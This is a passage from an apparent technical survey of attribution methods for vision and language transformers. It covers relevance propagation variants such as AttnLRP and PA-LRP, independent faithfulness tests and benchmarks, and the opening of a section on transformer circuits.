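Ali and colleagues tested the repair on nine datasets. In the restoring test, they started with an empty input, added words or image regions from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. In the removing test, they took away the least relevant parts first and measured the squared error in the model's output. The table shows the results for SST-2, a set of film reviews, and for handwritten digits:

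| Method | SST-2, restoring (higher is better) | SST-2, removing (lower) | Digits, restoring (higher) | Digits, removing (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.324 | 69.82 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 2.56 | 0.862 | 45.82 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.358 | 115.2 |
| GAE | 0.821 | 2.26 | 0.426 | 59.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.942 | 18.06 |
| Attention held constant | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.942 | 18.03 |
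| LayerNorm held constant | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.947 | 17.55 |
| Both held constant | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.948 | 17.49 |

The complete repair was best in both tests on all nine datasets. On SST-2, most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm repair, as expected if LayerNorm removes nearly all the relevance. Holding only attention constant helped much less, and on two datasets it slightly lowered the restoring score.

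On the digit task, GAE scored far below the last layer's raw attention, which it was meant to improve on, and rollout did worse than a random order in the removing test. Ali and colleagues suggest that these methods give too much relevance to the background. The network had only two layers, so rollout added only the first layer's attention and the residual connections to the last layer's attention, and this made the results worse.

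Applying these results to ViT would require further evidence. The digits were the only images in the study, and the model was a Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, which received each digit as a set of connected regions.

The digit results also raise doubt about how much conservation matters. The sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the model's output, so conservation failed badly. Yet the method ranked the regions nearly as well as the repaired version did, at 0.942 against 0.948. Conservation concerns the total of the scores, whereas both tests depend mainly on their order, so a method can get the total badly wrong and still find the right regions.

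### Sending relevance through the softmax

CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so no relevance reaches the queries and keys, and the method can't explain why a token attended where it did. *AttnLRP* instead divides the relevance of each attention output between the weights and the values, then passes the weights' share through the softmax to the queries and keys.

For a product of N factors, AttnLRP gives each factor 1/N of the relevance, so an attention weight and the value it multiplies get half each. This rule can be derived from a Taylor expansion or from Shapley values, which give all the factors equal credit because removing any one of them makes the product zero. Transformer attribution also splits relevance equally between the attention weight and the value, but it does so by rescaling the totals afterwards.

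For softmax, let z be the scores and a the resulting weights. The rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ × sum over k of R(aₖ))

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If these weights have relevance 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the scores receive about 0.068, 0.002 and 0. The remaining 0.33 goes to a bias term and is not propagated further. The researchers justify the bias by noting that softmax produces equal positive weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the input.

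If the relevance of each weight is proportional to the weight itself, the bracket in the rule is zero for every token. This happens, for example, when all tokens carry the same content, and zero is sensible there because it doesn't matter which token the model attended to.

According to the same paper, Transformer attribution passes relevance through softmax unchanged. This can make relevance values unstable when a score is close to zero, because softmax still gives that token a positive weight, which may have relevance. The next step of the backward pass then divides this relevance by a number near zero. In one example from a language model, relevance values reached 10¹⁵ under this rule, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. The researchers left Transformer attribution out of their comparison after seeing such instabilities in preliminary tests.

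AttnLRP treats LayerNorm much as Ali and colleagues do, and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions such as GELU, which closes the gap in the feed-forward block. For ViT, it also needs a remedy for noise. Gradients in deep networks can fluctuate sharply, and the resulting pixel maps look speckled. AttnLRP reduces the noise with the γ-rule, an existing LRP rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. If neuron j has a positive output and input i contributes zᵢ to it,

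share of input i = R(j) × (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / sum over k of (zₖ + γzₖ⁺)

where zᵢ⁺ is zᵢ if positive and zero otherwise. For a neuron with relevance 3 and contributions of 1, 1 and −0.5, the basic rule gives shares of 2, 2 and −1. With γ = 1 they are 1.71, 1.71 and −0.43. As γ grows, they approach 1.5, 1.5 and 0, the result of ignoring negative contributions altogether.

### What the γ-rule contributed

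The researchers evaluated the maps on 3,200 ImageNet photographs. They set pixels to zero, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two class-score curves. A larger area means a better map, and a random order scores about 0.

| Method | ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | ViT-Large, 16-pixel patches | ViT-Large, 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
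| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, basic rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

AttnLRP ranks first on every model, but the softmax rule contributes little to its lead. On ViT-Base, the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the full set of AttnLRP rules added only 0.13. An appendix to *AttnLRP* calls that last gain minimal for standard vision models and recommends skipping the softmax rule when speed matters.

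The large lead over GAE calls for some caution. As in the earlier tests of full LRP, the comparison is between pixel maps and patch maps, so the test removes differently shaped parts of the image for each. The researchers also chose the γ values by searching with the same kind of perturbation test, although they tuned some of the competing methods too, including rollout and GAE. They warn that other models may need different γ values.

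The softmax rule made a bigger difference in language models. On next-word prediction with LLaMA 2, replacing CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's in the attention layers alone raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49. Replacing them in the feed-forward blocks as well, which in LLaMA 2 multiply two activations together, raised it to 10.93.

### The same function with different scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) challenged the rule for products. The objection is based on implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same explanation.

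Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and this is also the relevance to be divided. A program has to multiply two of the numbers first:

- With (x₁x₂)x₃, the last multiplication gives 12 to the product x₁x₂ and 12 to x₃. The first 12 then splits into 6 and 6, so the scores are (6, 6, 12).
- With x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ receives 12 and the other two share 12, so the scores are (12, 6, 6).

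The function is the same however the program groups its inputs, and setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 24. Both sets of scores add up to 24, so we can't use conservation to decide which is right. Applying AttnLRP's rule to all three factors at once would give a third set of scores, (8, 8, 8).

To test this in a network, You and colleagues used attention without softmax, where the product of queries, keys and values can be grouped either way. They built two versions with the same weights, one for each grouping, which classified small images of digits with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP maps from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out scores, obtained by setting one pixel at a time to zero, were close to zero, at 0.07 and −0.07.

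Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions. But its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't make an explanation faithful either.

The objection is less damaging for ordinary transformers. Softmax stands between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped to give one model two conflicting AttnLRP maps. But the example does show that the equal split reflects the order of the calculation as well as the importance of the factors. Without softmax, computing attention first gives the values half of the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each, while multiplying the keys and values first gives the queries half.

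### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues also asked whether sending relevance through the softmax helps. They compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, using leave-one-out scores from masking single words, and ran a perturbation test similar to the one in the AttnLRP study:

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, perturbation | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, perturbation |
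|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, holding attention constant more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. When the softmax rule was switched off in only some layers, the largest gains came from the middle and later ones.

They suggest two reasons. First, softmax spreads attention evenly when there is no evidence favouring any word, and LRP then distributes relevance for this default behaviour. Second, the rule relies on the slope of softmax at the current scores, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a word is removed completely.

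The result is weaker than it looks from the 0.52 alone. On IMDB, which has longer reviews, the two methods were practically level. On SST, AttnLRP did slightly better in the perturbation test despite its much lower correlation. Leave-one-out did worse than both methods in that test, by a factor of two on IMDB, probably because blank-out scores handle redundant words poorly and a long review often makes the same point several times. For such texts, close agreement with leave-one-out is therefore not a reliable sign of a good ranking.

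You et al. did not run this comparison on images. For ViT, the best evidence is still the AttnLRP study, where the choice made little difference. Holding attention constant looks like the better default for ViT, since it is simpler and loses very little accuracy. A user who wants to know why a token attended to a particular patch still needs a rule for the softmax.

### Relevance for positions

When LRP reaches the sum of a patch vector and its position embedding, part of the relevance belongs to the position, and earlier methods dropped that part. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, a group that includes Chefer and Wolf, keep it. If E is one component of the patch embedding, P the same component of the position embedding, and R the relevance of their sum, the position's share is

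R(P) = R × P / (E + P)

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If E is 0.3, P is 0.9 and R is 1.2, the position receives 0.9 and the patch content 0.3, so a method that ignored positions would lose three quarters of the relevance. The new method, PA-LRP, adds the position's share to the score of the patch at that position. It otherwise uses AttnLRP's rules. For models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer, it collects a separate positional share from each layer.

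PA-LRP does not conserve relevance in the final map because its last step discards the negative shares and adds up only the positive ones. Bakish and colleagues nevertheless present conservation as a main reason for including positions.

They tested the method on DeiT, a family of ViTs that need less training data, with the perturbation and segmentation tests that Chefer and colleagues had used:

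| Model and method | Negative perturbation, predicted class (higher is better) | Positive perturbation, predicted class (lower) | Positive perturbation, true class (lower) | Intersection over union (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AttnLRP | 52.19 | 10.78 | 8.03 | 50.10 |
| Base, PA-LRP | 54.97 | 9.92 | 9.24 | 51.40 |
| Small, AttnLRP | 50.66 | 10.51 | 9.76 | 50.00 |
| Small, PA-LRP | 53.48 | 9.14 | 8.48 | 51.70 |
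| Tiny, AttnLRP | 43.83 | 2.80 | 2.50 | 52.85 |
| Tiny, PA-LRP | 50.13 | 3.58 | 3.21 | 55.92 |

PA-LRP is better than AttnLRP at identifying patches that the model doesn't need, and its maps match human-drawn outlines slightly more closely. It is no more reliable at finding the patches that matter most, since it does worse in three of the six positive perturbation comparisons. Both results are consistent with the example maps, in which positional relevance spreads across the whole object while AttnLRP highlights a few patches.

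It is less certain that the added scores measure the importance of position. The perturbation test removes a patch's pixels but not its position embedding, which is what received the added relevance. Bakish and colleagues found that positional scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP in several tests on language models, and they take this as evidence of a distinct and important signal. For a model like DeiT, though, the content and position scores come from dividing the relevance of the same vector, so some similarity between their maps is expected.

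### Rules for operations instead of layers

Writing LRP rules layer by layer is laborious, and the AttnLRP software requires a modified copy of every model it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines the rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its method, DynamicLRP, applies these rules by following backward the record of operations that deep learning software already keeps to compute gradients.

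The difficulty is that the record often lacks the numbers that LRP needs. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms whatever their values, so the software doesn't store a and b. But LRP can't divide the relevance of the sum without them. DynamicLRP handles this with a placeholder called a promise:

1. At the addition, it postpones the division and continues down both branches.
2. On each branch, it searches for an earlier operation whose output it can recover from stored values.
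3. It repeats the forward calculation from there to reconstruct a and b.
4. It divides the relevance and passes the shares down the branches it has already followed.

Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. For a single pair of numbers, this gives the same shares as Chefer and colleagues' rescaling, and it also hides when one of them worked against the result. But the absolute-value rule applies to every entry, so no individual share can grow without bound, whereas the rescaling limits only the totals of two vectors.

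DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations recorded in 15 models, including ViT, speech recognition models and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On ViT-Base, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between perturbation curves. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second against AttnLRP's 6.0, but used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB. The tie is unsurprising, because Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP to imitate AttnLRP. They also skipped the softmax in this run, so it doesn't test their softmax rule.

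DynamicLRP makes existing rules much easier to apply, but doesn't make them more faithful. If anything, the objection from You and colleagues applies to it more strongly, because programmers can often write the same layer with different basic operations, and an explanation built from those operations may change when the code does.

### Dividing relevance between attention and the residual connection

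Rollout gives the residual connection half of the weight in every layer and treats all heads alike. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) replaces both conventions with quantities measured from the image. Despite the paper's title, its method, GradSkip, is closer to a weighted rollout than to LRP, since it passes relevance between tokens through attention matrices and doesn't apply a separate propagation rule to each operation.

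GradSkip weights each head by how much it attends to tokens with large gradients and by how unevenly it spreads its attention, measured by the Gini coefficient. The second criterion assumes that sharply focused heads are informative. That is doubtful for ViTs, where some heads attend to the patch at a fixed offset whatever the image shows.

To divide relevance between attention and the residual connection, GradSkip compares a layer's output Oₗ with its input Oₗ₋₁:

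attention's share = sum of |∇Oₗ × Oₗ| / (sum of |∇Oₗ × Oₗ| + sum of |∇Oₗ × Oₗ₋₁|)

The sums run over all patches and vector components, and the residual connection gets the rest. Buratti and colleagues point out that a layer may change some tokens a lot and others very little, which is a good reason to abandon a fixed share. However, their formula produces one share for the whole layer, so all its tokens are still treated the same.

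Another problem arises if Oₗ is the layer's full output, as the paper describes it, because Oₗ then already includes what the residual connection carried. If a layer changes nothing, Oₗ equals Oₗ₋₁ and attention's share is one half, as in rollout, when it should be zero. Taking absolute values also counts evidence against the class as relevance.

Buratti and colleagues report that GradSkip achieves state-of-the-art faithfulness on ImageNet and on BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, using less than a fourteenth of the computation that the best existing methods need. The saving is plausible, since GradSkip needs one pass with gradients while perturbation methods run the model many times. The faithfulness results may also be sound, but they would be evidence that GradSkip ranks patches well, not that its formula measures how much each layer relies on the residual connection.

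## What independent tests found

Most published results for these methods come from the people who designed them. Nearly all use the two measurements that Chefer and colleagues chose in 2021: removing pixels in the order of a map's scores, and comparing the map with an outline of the object. Later researchers questioned both measurements, tested something that neither covers, and reran or extended the original comparisons. Although they were independent of the 2021 papers, some were promoting new methods of their own and so had a stake in the results.

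### What the 2021 measurements miss

Removing patches produces images unlike any that the model saw in training. If the model's confidence drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strange blank areas. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, add that the meaning of an image depends on relations between its parts, which removal destroys. They compare this to a couple with a child. Without either parent there would be no child, so a removal test would assign all the credit to each of them.

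A removal score depends on how the researcher removes pixels as well as on the heatmap. Cui and Fan offer no experiment on this point, but one by Jia and colleagues supports it. In their study of semiconductor wafers, they compared four classifiers, each with its own explanation method, by setting the highest-ranked pixels to zero and recording how fast the classifier lost confidence. When they blurred the pixels instead, the ranking of the four classifiers and their methods reversed.

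Judging an explanation by its overlap with a human-drawn outline has a different weakness. According to Cui and Fan, this assumes that people recognise objects in the best possible way and that the model has learned to do the same.

In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) show that overlap can change by a factor of three while faithfulness hardly improves. They varied a temperature that controls how evenly their own explanation method spreads the attention weights. Raising it from 1 to 2 increased intersection over union from 0.105 to 0.370, and raising it to 3 lowered the overlap to 0.206. The score on a removal test, which reflects how well the method ranks patches, rose only from 0.447 to 0.463 and then 0.490.

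A map can get a high overlap score without using the image. As a control, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, scored the same soft-edged spot in the centre of every photograph. The spot had higher average precision and intersection over union than every explanation method they compared, because the objects in their ImageNet photographs are mostly large and central.

Cui and Fan would replace both measurements with what they call attribution error, which checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and a baseline input, such as a black image. If the output is 0.1 for the baseline and 0.9 for the real image, the scores should total 0.8. The check is precise but weak, because different maps can have the same total. Two patches could score 0.4 each, or one could score 0.8 and the other nothing, and both maps would pass.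 Cui and Fan also say the check can't be applied to GAE, so it can't settle how GAE compares with other methods.

The 2021 measurements also reveal little about sign. An overlap test can't show whether a bright region raised or lowered the class score. A removal test could in principle, since removing evidence against the class should increase confidence, but it averages over so many removals that an error in the highest-ranked region has little effect on the result.

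### Whether the top-scored input helps or hurts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test of the sign alone. It finds the word or image region with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

ΔC = confidence with the full input − confidence without the top-scored part

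The explanation fails if ΔC and the score have opposite signs. Suppose a model answers "donut" with a confidence of 0.70, and the map gives its highest score, 0.3, to one region. If removing that region raises the confidence to 0.75, ΔC is −0.05 and the map fails, because the region was lowering the model's confidence in its answer. The map would have passed if it had given the region a score of −0.3.

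Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on six tasks and nine datasets. The transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about photographs from the VQA 2.0 and GQA datasets. To reduce the problem of unnatural inputs, the researchers averaged the results of three ways of removing each word or region: deleting it, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token (a vector of zeros for an image region).

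The table shows averages for the transformers. The last column gives the result of an ordinary removal test, which measures the area under the performance curve as the highest-ranked inputs are removed.

| Method | Wrong sign (lower is better) | Removal test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8% | 0.581 |
| Input × gradient | 50.1% | 0.560 |
| Partial LRP | 46.1% | 0.471 |
| Raw attention | 45.4% | 0.477 |
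| Rollout | 43.4% | 0.533 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 42.3% | 0.472 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% | 0.551 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 28.7% | 0.538 |
| Transformer attribution | 26.5% | 0.458 |
| GAE | 21.2% | 0.451 |

Raw attention and rollout are barely better than random scores at finding an input that supports the answer. Chefer and colleagues' two methods do much better, though even GAE is wrong about one time in five. The rankings in the two columns also differ. Raw attention beats the last-layer product of attention and gradient in the removal test, but its top-scored input has the wrong sign far more often. When Liu and colleagues grouped individual LXMERT explanations by how often they violated the rule, four existing faithfulness measures scored every group almost the same.

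The researchers say raw attention fails because its scores are never negative. That can't be the whole reason, because GAE's scores are never negative either. For any method without negative scores, the test only checks whether removing the top-scored input lowers the model's confidence. GAE passes more often because it discards negative products of attention and gradient, which keeps many harmful inputs from getting the top score. Its map still can't show which inputs counted against the answer.

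In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the components of the product of attention and gradient. On VQA 2.0, the top-scored input had the wrong sign in 40% of cases for raw attention and 6% for attention times gradient. Using just the sign of the gradient gave 27%, and using just its size gave 25%. They emphasise that the sign helps, but the size helped about as much, and the large improvement required both.

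They don't name the model behind these figures. The 6% rate is far below the 28.7% that the last-layer product averaged on VisualBERT and LXMERT, and is too low to expect from a transformer. Depth may partly explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to simpler text classifiers, almost every method gave the wrong sign more often.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on changes in confidence is a limitation, even with three ways of removing an input, and that model biases can affect the result. They also say that failing the test doesn't make attention-based explanations meaningless, and that generalising across models and tasks is hard. Another limitation is that the rule treats a change of 0.001 like a change of 0.5. If LXMERT can answer from the question alone, removing one image region may hardly affect its confidence, and the sign of such a small change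 is weak evidence about the explanation.

### A rerun of the segmentation results

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, checked some of Chefer and colleagues' numbers while trying to reproduce a later paper by Hu and colleagues (2024). Hu and colleagues aimed to make heatmaps more stable when someone alters the image to mislead the model. They add random noise to the image, then remove the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to the ViT.

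Kurek and colleagues first repeated the 2021 segmentation test on unaltered images. They did this with Chefer and colleagues' code and again with a demonstration notebook from Hu and colleagues. The figures are intersection over union, in percent:

| Method | Published in 2021 | Rerun with the 2021 code | Rerun with the notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 46.37 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 55.42 | 55.42 | 59.86 |
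| Grad-CAM | 40.82 | 41.31 | 41.31 |
| Full LRP | 32.89 | 32.73 | 40.65 |
| Transformer attribution | 61.95 | 61.99 | 61.99 |

The original code reproduces the published results almost exactly. The notebook gives much higher scores for rollout and full LRP, and Kurek and colleagues trace the difference to how the notebook propagates relevance through linear layers.

That explanation makes sense for LRP, but it's unclear why it would apply to rollout, which doesn't propagate relevance. The notebook may use a version of rollout, found in some copies of Chefer and colleagues' code, that multiplies relevance matrices instead of attention matrices. Whatever the cause, Transformer attribution leads rollout by 6.57 points with one version of the software and by 2.13 with the other.

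Transformer attribution lost its lead when Kurek and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, in whatever direction most misled the model. On ViT, transformer attribution and the notebook's rollout both had an overlap of 0.52. On DeiT, rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.48 against 0.46.

Kurek and colleagues often could not reproduce the figures that Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 for the older methods under attack. Hu and colleagues report an overlap of 0.60 for LRP and 0.58 for Grad-CAM, while Kurek and colleagues found 0.40 and 0.42. The methods also rank differently, with LRP second in the 2024 paper and last in the rerun. Kurek and colleagues also noticed that the 2024 scores rise from one method to the next in nearly equal steps on all three datasets. Hu and colleagues told them that the public code was out of date but did not supply a newer version, so the reason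 for the differences remains unknown.

Kurek and colleagues matched the 2021 results exactly, but only on the overlap test. They also ran removal tests, but on 4,000 images instead of 50,000 and without Grad-CAM or LRP. Their rerun therefore shows that the segmentation scores are reproducible, but it doesn't answer the objection that such scores may not measure faithfulness.

### One kind of object or two

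Su and Luo's BiCAM method keeps negative scores, so it can mark both what supports a class and what counts against it. In effect, it multiplies each patch's attention weight by its gradient, then adds up the products over all heads and the last eight of ViT-Base's twelve layers, whereas rollout and GAE multiply layers together.

The test comparing BiCAM with older methods removed each image's 196 patches one at a time, first from least to most important and then in the opposite order. The faithfulness score is the area under the accuracy curve for the first order minus the area for the second, so higher is better. The test used ImageNet and two-class images from VOC and COCO.

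| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.2685 | 0.1481 | 0.1805 |
| LRP-based method | 0.3404 | 0.4030 | 0.3980 |
| AG-CAM | 0.3691 | 0.4270 | 0.4141 |
| BiCAM | 0.3824 | 0.4626 | 0.4410 |

The LRP-based method appears to be Transformer attribution, which, like AG-CAM, combines attention with class gradients. Rollout scores modestly lower than the LRP-based method on ImageNet, but less than half as high on the two-class images.

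Su and Luo say only that rollout smooths out differences between tokens. That could explain a general weakness, but the much larger gap on two-class images is more likely because rollout gives the same map for every class. Suppose a dog and a cat cover 40 patches each and the researcher wants to explain "dog". With a good class-specific map, the test removes the 40 dog patches first. With a map that ranks both animals equally, the same number of steps removes only about 20 dog patches, leaving half the dog visible.

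The results for the two removal orders fit this explanation. On VOC, rollout trails the LRP-based method by a total of 0.255, and 0.194 of that comes from removing the most important patches first. On ImageNet, the two orders contribute about equally to the gap. BiCAM's ablations also support the explanation. With only the last layer, BiCAM still scored 0.350 on VOC, compared with 0.148 for rollout with all twelve. Much of what rollout lacks on these images therefore seems to be class information, which more layers of attention can't supply.

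The evidence isn't conclusive, because the datasets differ in other ways. The accuracy curves are much higher on VOC and COCO than on ImageNet, which suggests the prediction task is easier, so the gaps aren't quite on the same scale. A cleaner test would be to explain both classes in each image and check whether the two maps lead to different predictions. Su and Luo also chose BiCAM's settings on VOC, which may somewhat exaggerate its lead there but doesn't affect the comparison between rollout and the LRP-based method.

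The overlap results from the same study are quite different. On ImageNet, rollout had an intersection over union of 0.360 and the LRP-based method only 0.203. Of the pixels that the LRP-based method marked, 91% were on the object, but they covered only 22% of it. Su and Luo counted a pixel as marked if its score exceeded half of the range between the map's lowest and highest values, a level that few pixels reach in a map with sharp peaks. Chefer and colleagues used the map's mean as the cut-off, and Transformer attribution scored well above rollout. If the LRP-based method is indeed Transformer attribution, a different cut-off may be enough to reverse the order.

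### Benchmarks across architectures

Many newer vision transformers are more complex than ViT. Some restrict attention to local windows, merge patches between layers, or replace softmax with an operation that needs less compute. HiLRP is a form of relevance propagation for such models. It reduces their layers to four kinds of operation (linear maps, products of two activations, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement) and defines one rule for each.

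Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 other methods on ten architectures, two of them convolutional networks. Their main test, the Pointing Game, asks whether the highest-scoring pixel in a map falls on the object. Each combination of method and model was tested on 100 images. The table shows six of the methods on the two models with ViT's original design:

| Method | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base |
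|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Attention-gradient method | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.48 |

LIME hides groups of pixels and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Rollout has the lowest score of all 15 methods on DeiT-Base. On ViT-Base, two gradient methods tie with it and only Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, does worse, at 0.49. Rollout can't run on the other eight models because they lack the global attention matrices and [CLS] token that it needs. HiLRP, whose designers made the benchmark, has the highest average over all the transformers, but several older methods beat it on ViT-Base. The table doesn't name either of Chefer and colleagues' methods, so it doesn't show how they would rank.

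The benchmark also shows that a method can locate objects well even when its relevance scores do not sum to the class score. Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five newer architectures without adding rules for their special layers. On four of them, the relevance that reached the input summed to zero, and on the fifth it summed to about three times the class score. Yet the highest-scoring pixel was on the object 80% to 98% of the time. HiLRP avoids these extremes but conserves relevance only loosely from end to end, with between 13% and 77% of the class score reaching the pixels.

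*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on seven vision transformers and one convolutional network. The two papers share a first author and most of their Pointing Game figures, although the reported sample is 100 images in one and 1,000 in the other. They should therefore count as one body of evidence.

In the second paper's Pointing Game, a randomly placed point would score 0.61, because the target is a rectangle around the object and the rectangles are large. Rollout's 0.64 on ViT-Base is therefore barely above chance. Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on Swin in the Pointing Game, but only 0.51 in the paper's stricter test, which measures the share of the map's total score that lies within the object's exact outline. A random map would get 0.18. The researchers did not run this test on rollout.

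Rollout has the most stable maps. On ViT-Base, its sensitivity to small changes in the image was 0.090, compared with 0.186 for the next best method and 1.939 for Grad-CAM. But its maps are nearly flat, and a blank map would be perfectly stable. Stability is useful only if the map also identifies the right patches, and rollout's maps showed little sign of doing so in the location test.

Methods that worked well on one architecture often did poorly on another. The average rank correlation between how the methods ranked on two models was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on the convolutional network but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention instead of softmax. A method's success on convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a transformer.

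One common measure of faithfulness was uninformative. It hides random groups of pixels and correlates the change in the output with the total score of the hidden pixels. Average correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 across all methods and models, while correlations for individual images varied by about 0.23. These models are robust enough that hiding a few pixels hardly changes their output. The researchers limit this finding to their settings of 224 pixels hidden at a time and 20 trials per image.

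*Does Explainability Transfer?* also takes the absolute value of every score before evaluating a map, so a region that strongly reduces the class score counts as strongly highlighted. The evaluation therefore does not reward a method for separating positive from negative evidence, an omission that Liu and colleagues had criticised four years earlier.

### Rollout as a direct readout

Jia and colleagues' native-readout hypothesis is that an explanation tends to be more faithful the closer it stays to the operations that produce the model's decision. This is an argument for rollout, which uses ViT's attention matrices directly, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients.

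The researchers tested the hypothesis on wafer maps, 64 by 64 grids that show which chips on a silicon wafer are defective. Each classifier had to recognise eight defect patterns and a defect-free class. They removed pixels from most to least important and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. A small ViT with rollout scored 0.211, and three other models with Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. ViT was the least accurate of the four classifiers, so higher accuracy doesn't explain its better score.

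A control experiment used RISE, which treats the model as a black box. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and rates each pixel by how confident the model is when that pixel is visible. All four models scored around 0.1 with RISE. This suggests that the large gap came from the explanation methods and not from the models, but RISE also beat rollout by a wide margin. Jia and colleagues therefore describe the hypothesis as a guide to which methods suit which models, not as a guarantee that direct readouts are best.

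The comparison with Grad-CAM is also uneven in resolution. On these small images, the last stage of Swin has a grid of only 2 by 2 cells, while ViT has 16 by 16 patches. A map with four cells can't single out a small defect. Jia and colleagues treat coarse resolution as one form of distance from the model's decision, so the result is consistent with their hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence that attention weights are better than gradients. Rollout's advantage over Grad-CAM also depends on the test, since the ranking reversed when they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero.

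Comparing several methods on the same model is a fairer test. Jia and colleagues left out Transformer attribution because they wanted the most direct readout available. When other researchers compared methods on the same model, those that use gradients generally did better than rollout. This was true on ViT-Base in Su and Luo's removal tests, on VisualBERT and LXMERT in the sign test, and on ViT-Base and DeiT-Base in the Pointing Game. If closeness to the attention matrices mattered most, rollout should have ranked near the top in these comparisons.

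Wafer maps may also suit rollout unusually well. Each has one label and usually only one defect pattern, so rollout loses little by ignoring the class. It does not have this advantage on the two-class photographs.

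## Links to later work on transformer mechanisms

All the methods so far score parts of the input. From late 2021, a growing number of researchers instead studied the parts of the network, asking what each attention head, neuron or learned feature computes and how the results combine into a prediction. They call this field mechanistic interpretability and use "circuit" for a group of components that together produce some behaviour.

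We can't answer these questions from an input heatmap, even a faithful one, because different computations can produce the same map. Suppose two heads attend to the same patch. In one model, the first head adds 3 to the class score and the second adds nothing. In another, the first adds 5 and the second subtracts 2. Both maps give the patch a score of 3, but switching off the second head changes nothing in the first model and raises the class score by 2 in the other.

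Some of the mathematics from 2020 and 2021 reappears in this later work. Some later papers cite or reuse the earlier methods. Others contain similar formulas that seem to have been found separately, and the similarity alone isn't evidence of influence.

### A transformer as a sum over paths

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small language models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. It treats all the network's residual connections as one channel, the residual stream, which every head reads from and adds to.

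Let X hold the token vectors, one per row. Each head h has an attention matrix A(h) and a value-output matrix W(h), which is the head's value matrix multiplied by its part of the final linear map. The first layer then computes

X′ = X + sum over h of A(h) X W(h)

The attention matrix determines which tokens information moves between, while the value-output matrix determines which part of that information moves and how it changes.

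The attention matrices depend on the input, so the whole calculation isn't linear. Elhage and colleagues get around this by running the model once, recording the attention matrices, and holding them fixed. Everything else is then linear. If the second layer has heads g with attention matrices B(g) and value-output matrices U(g), its output is

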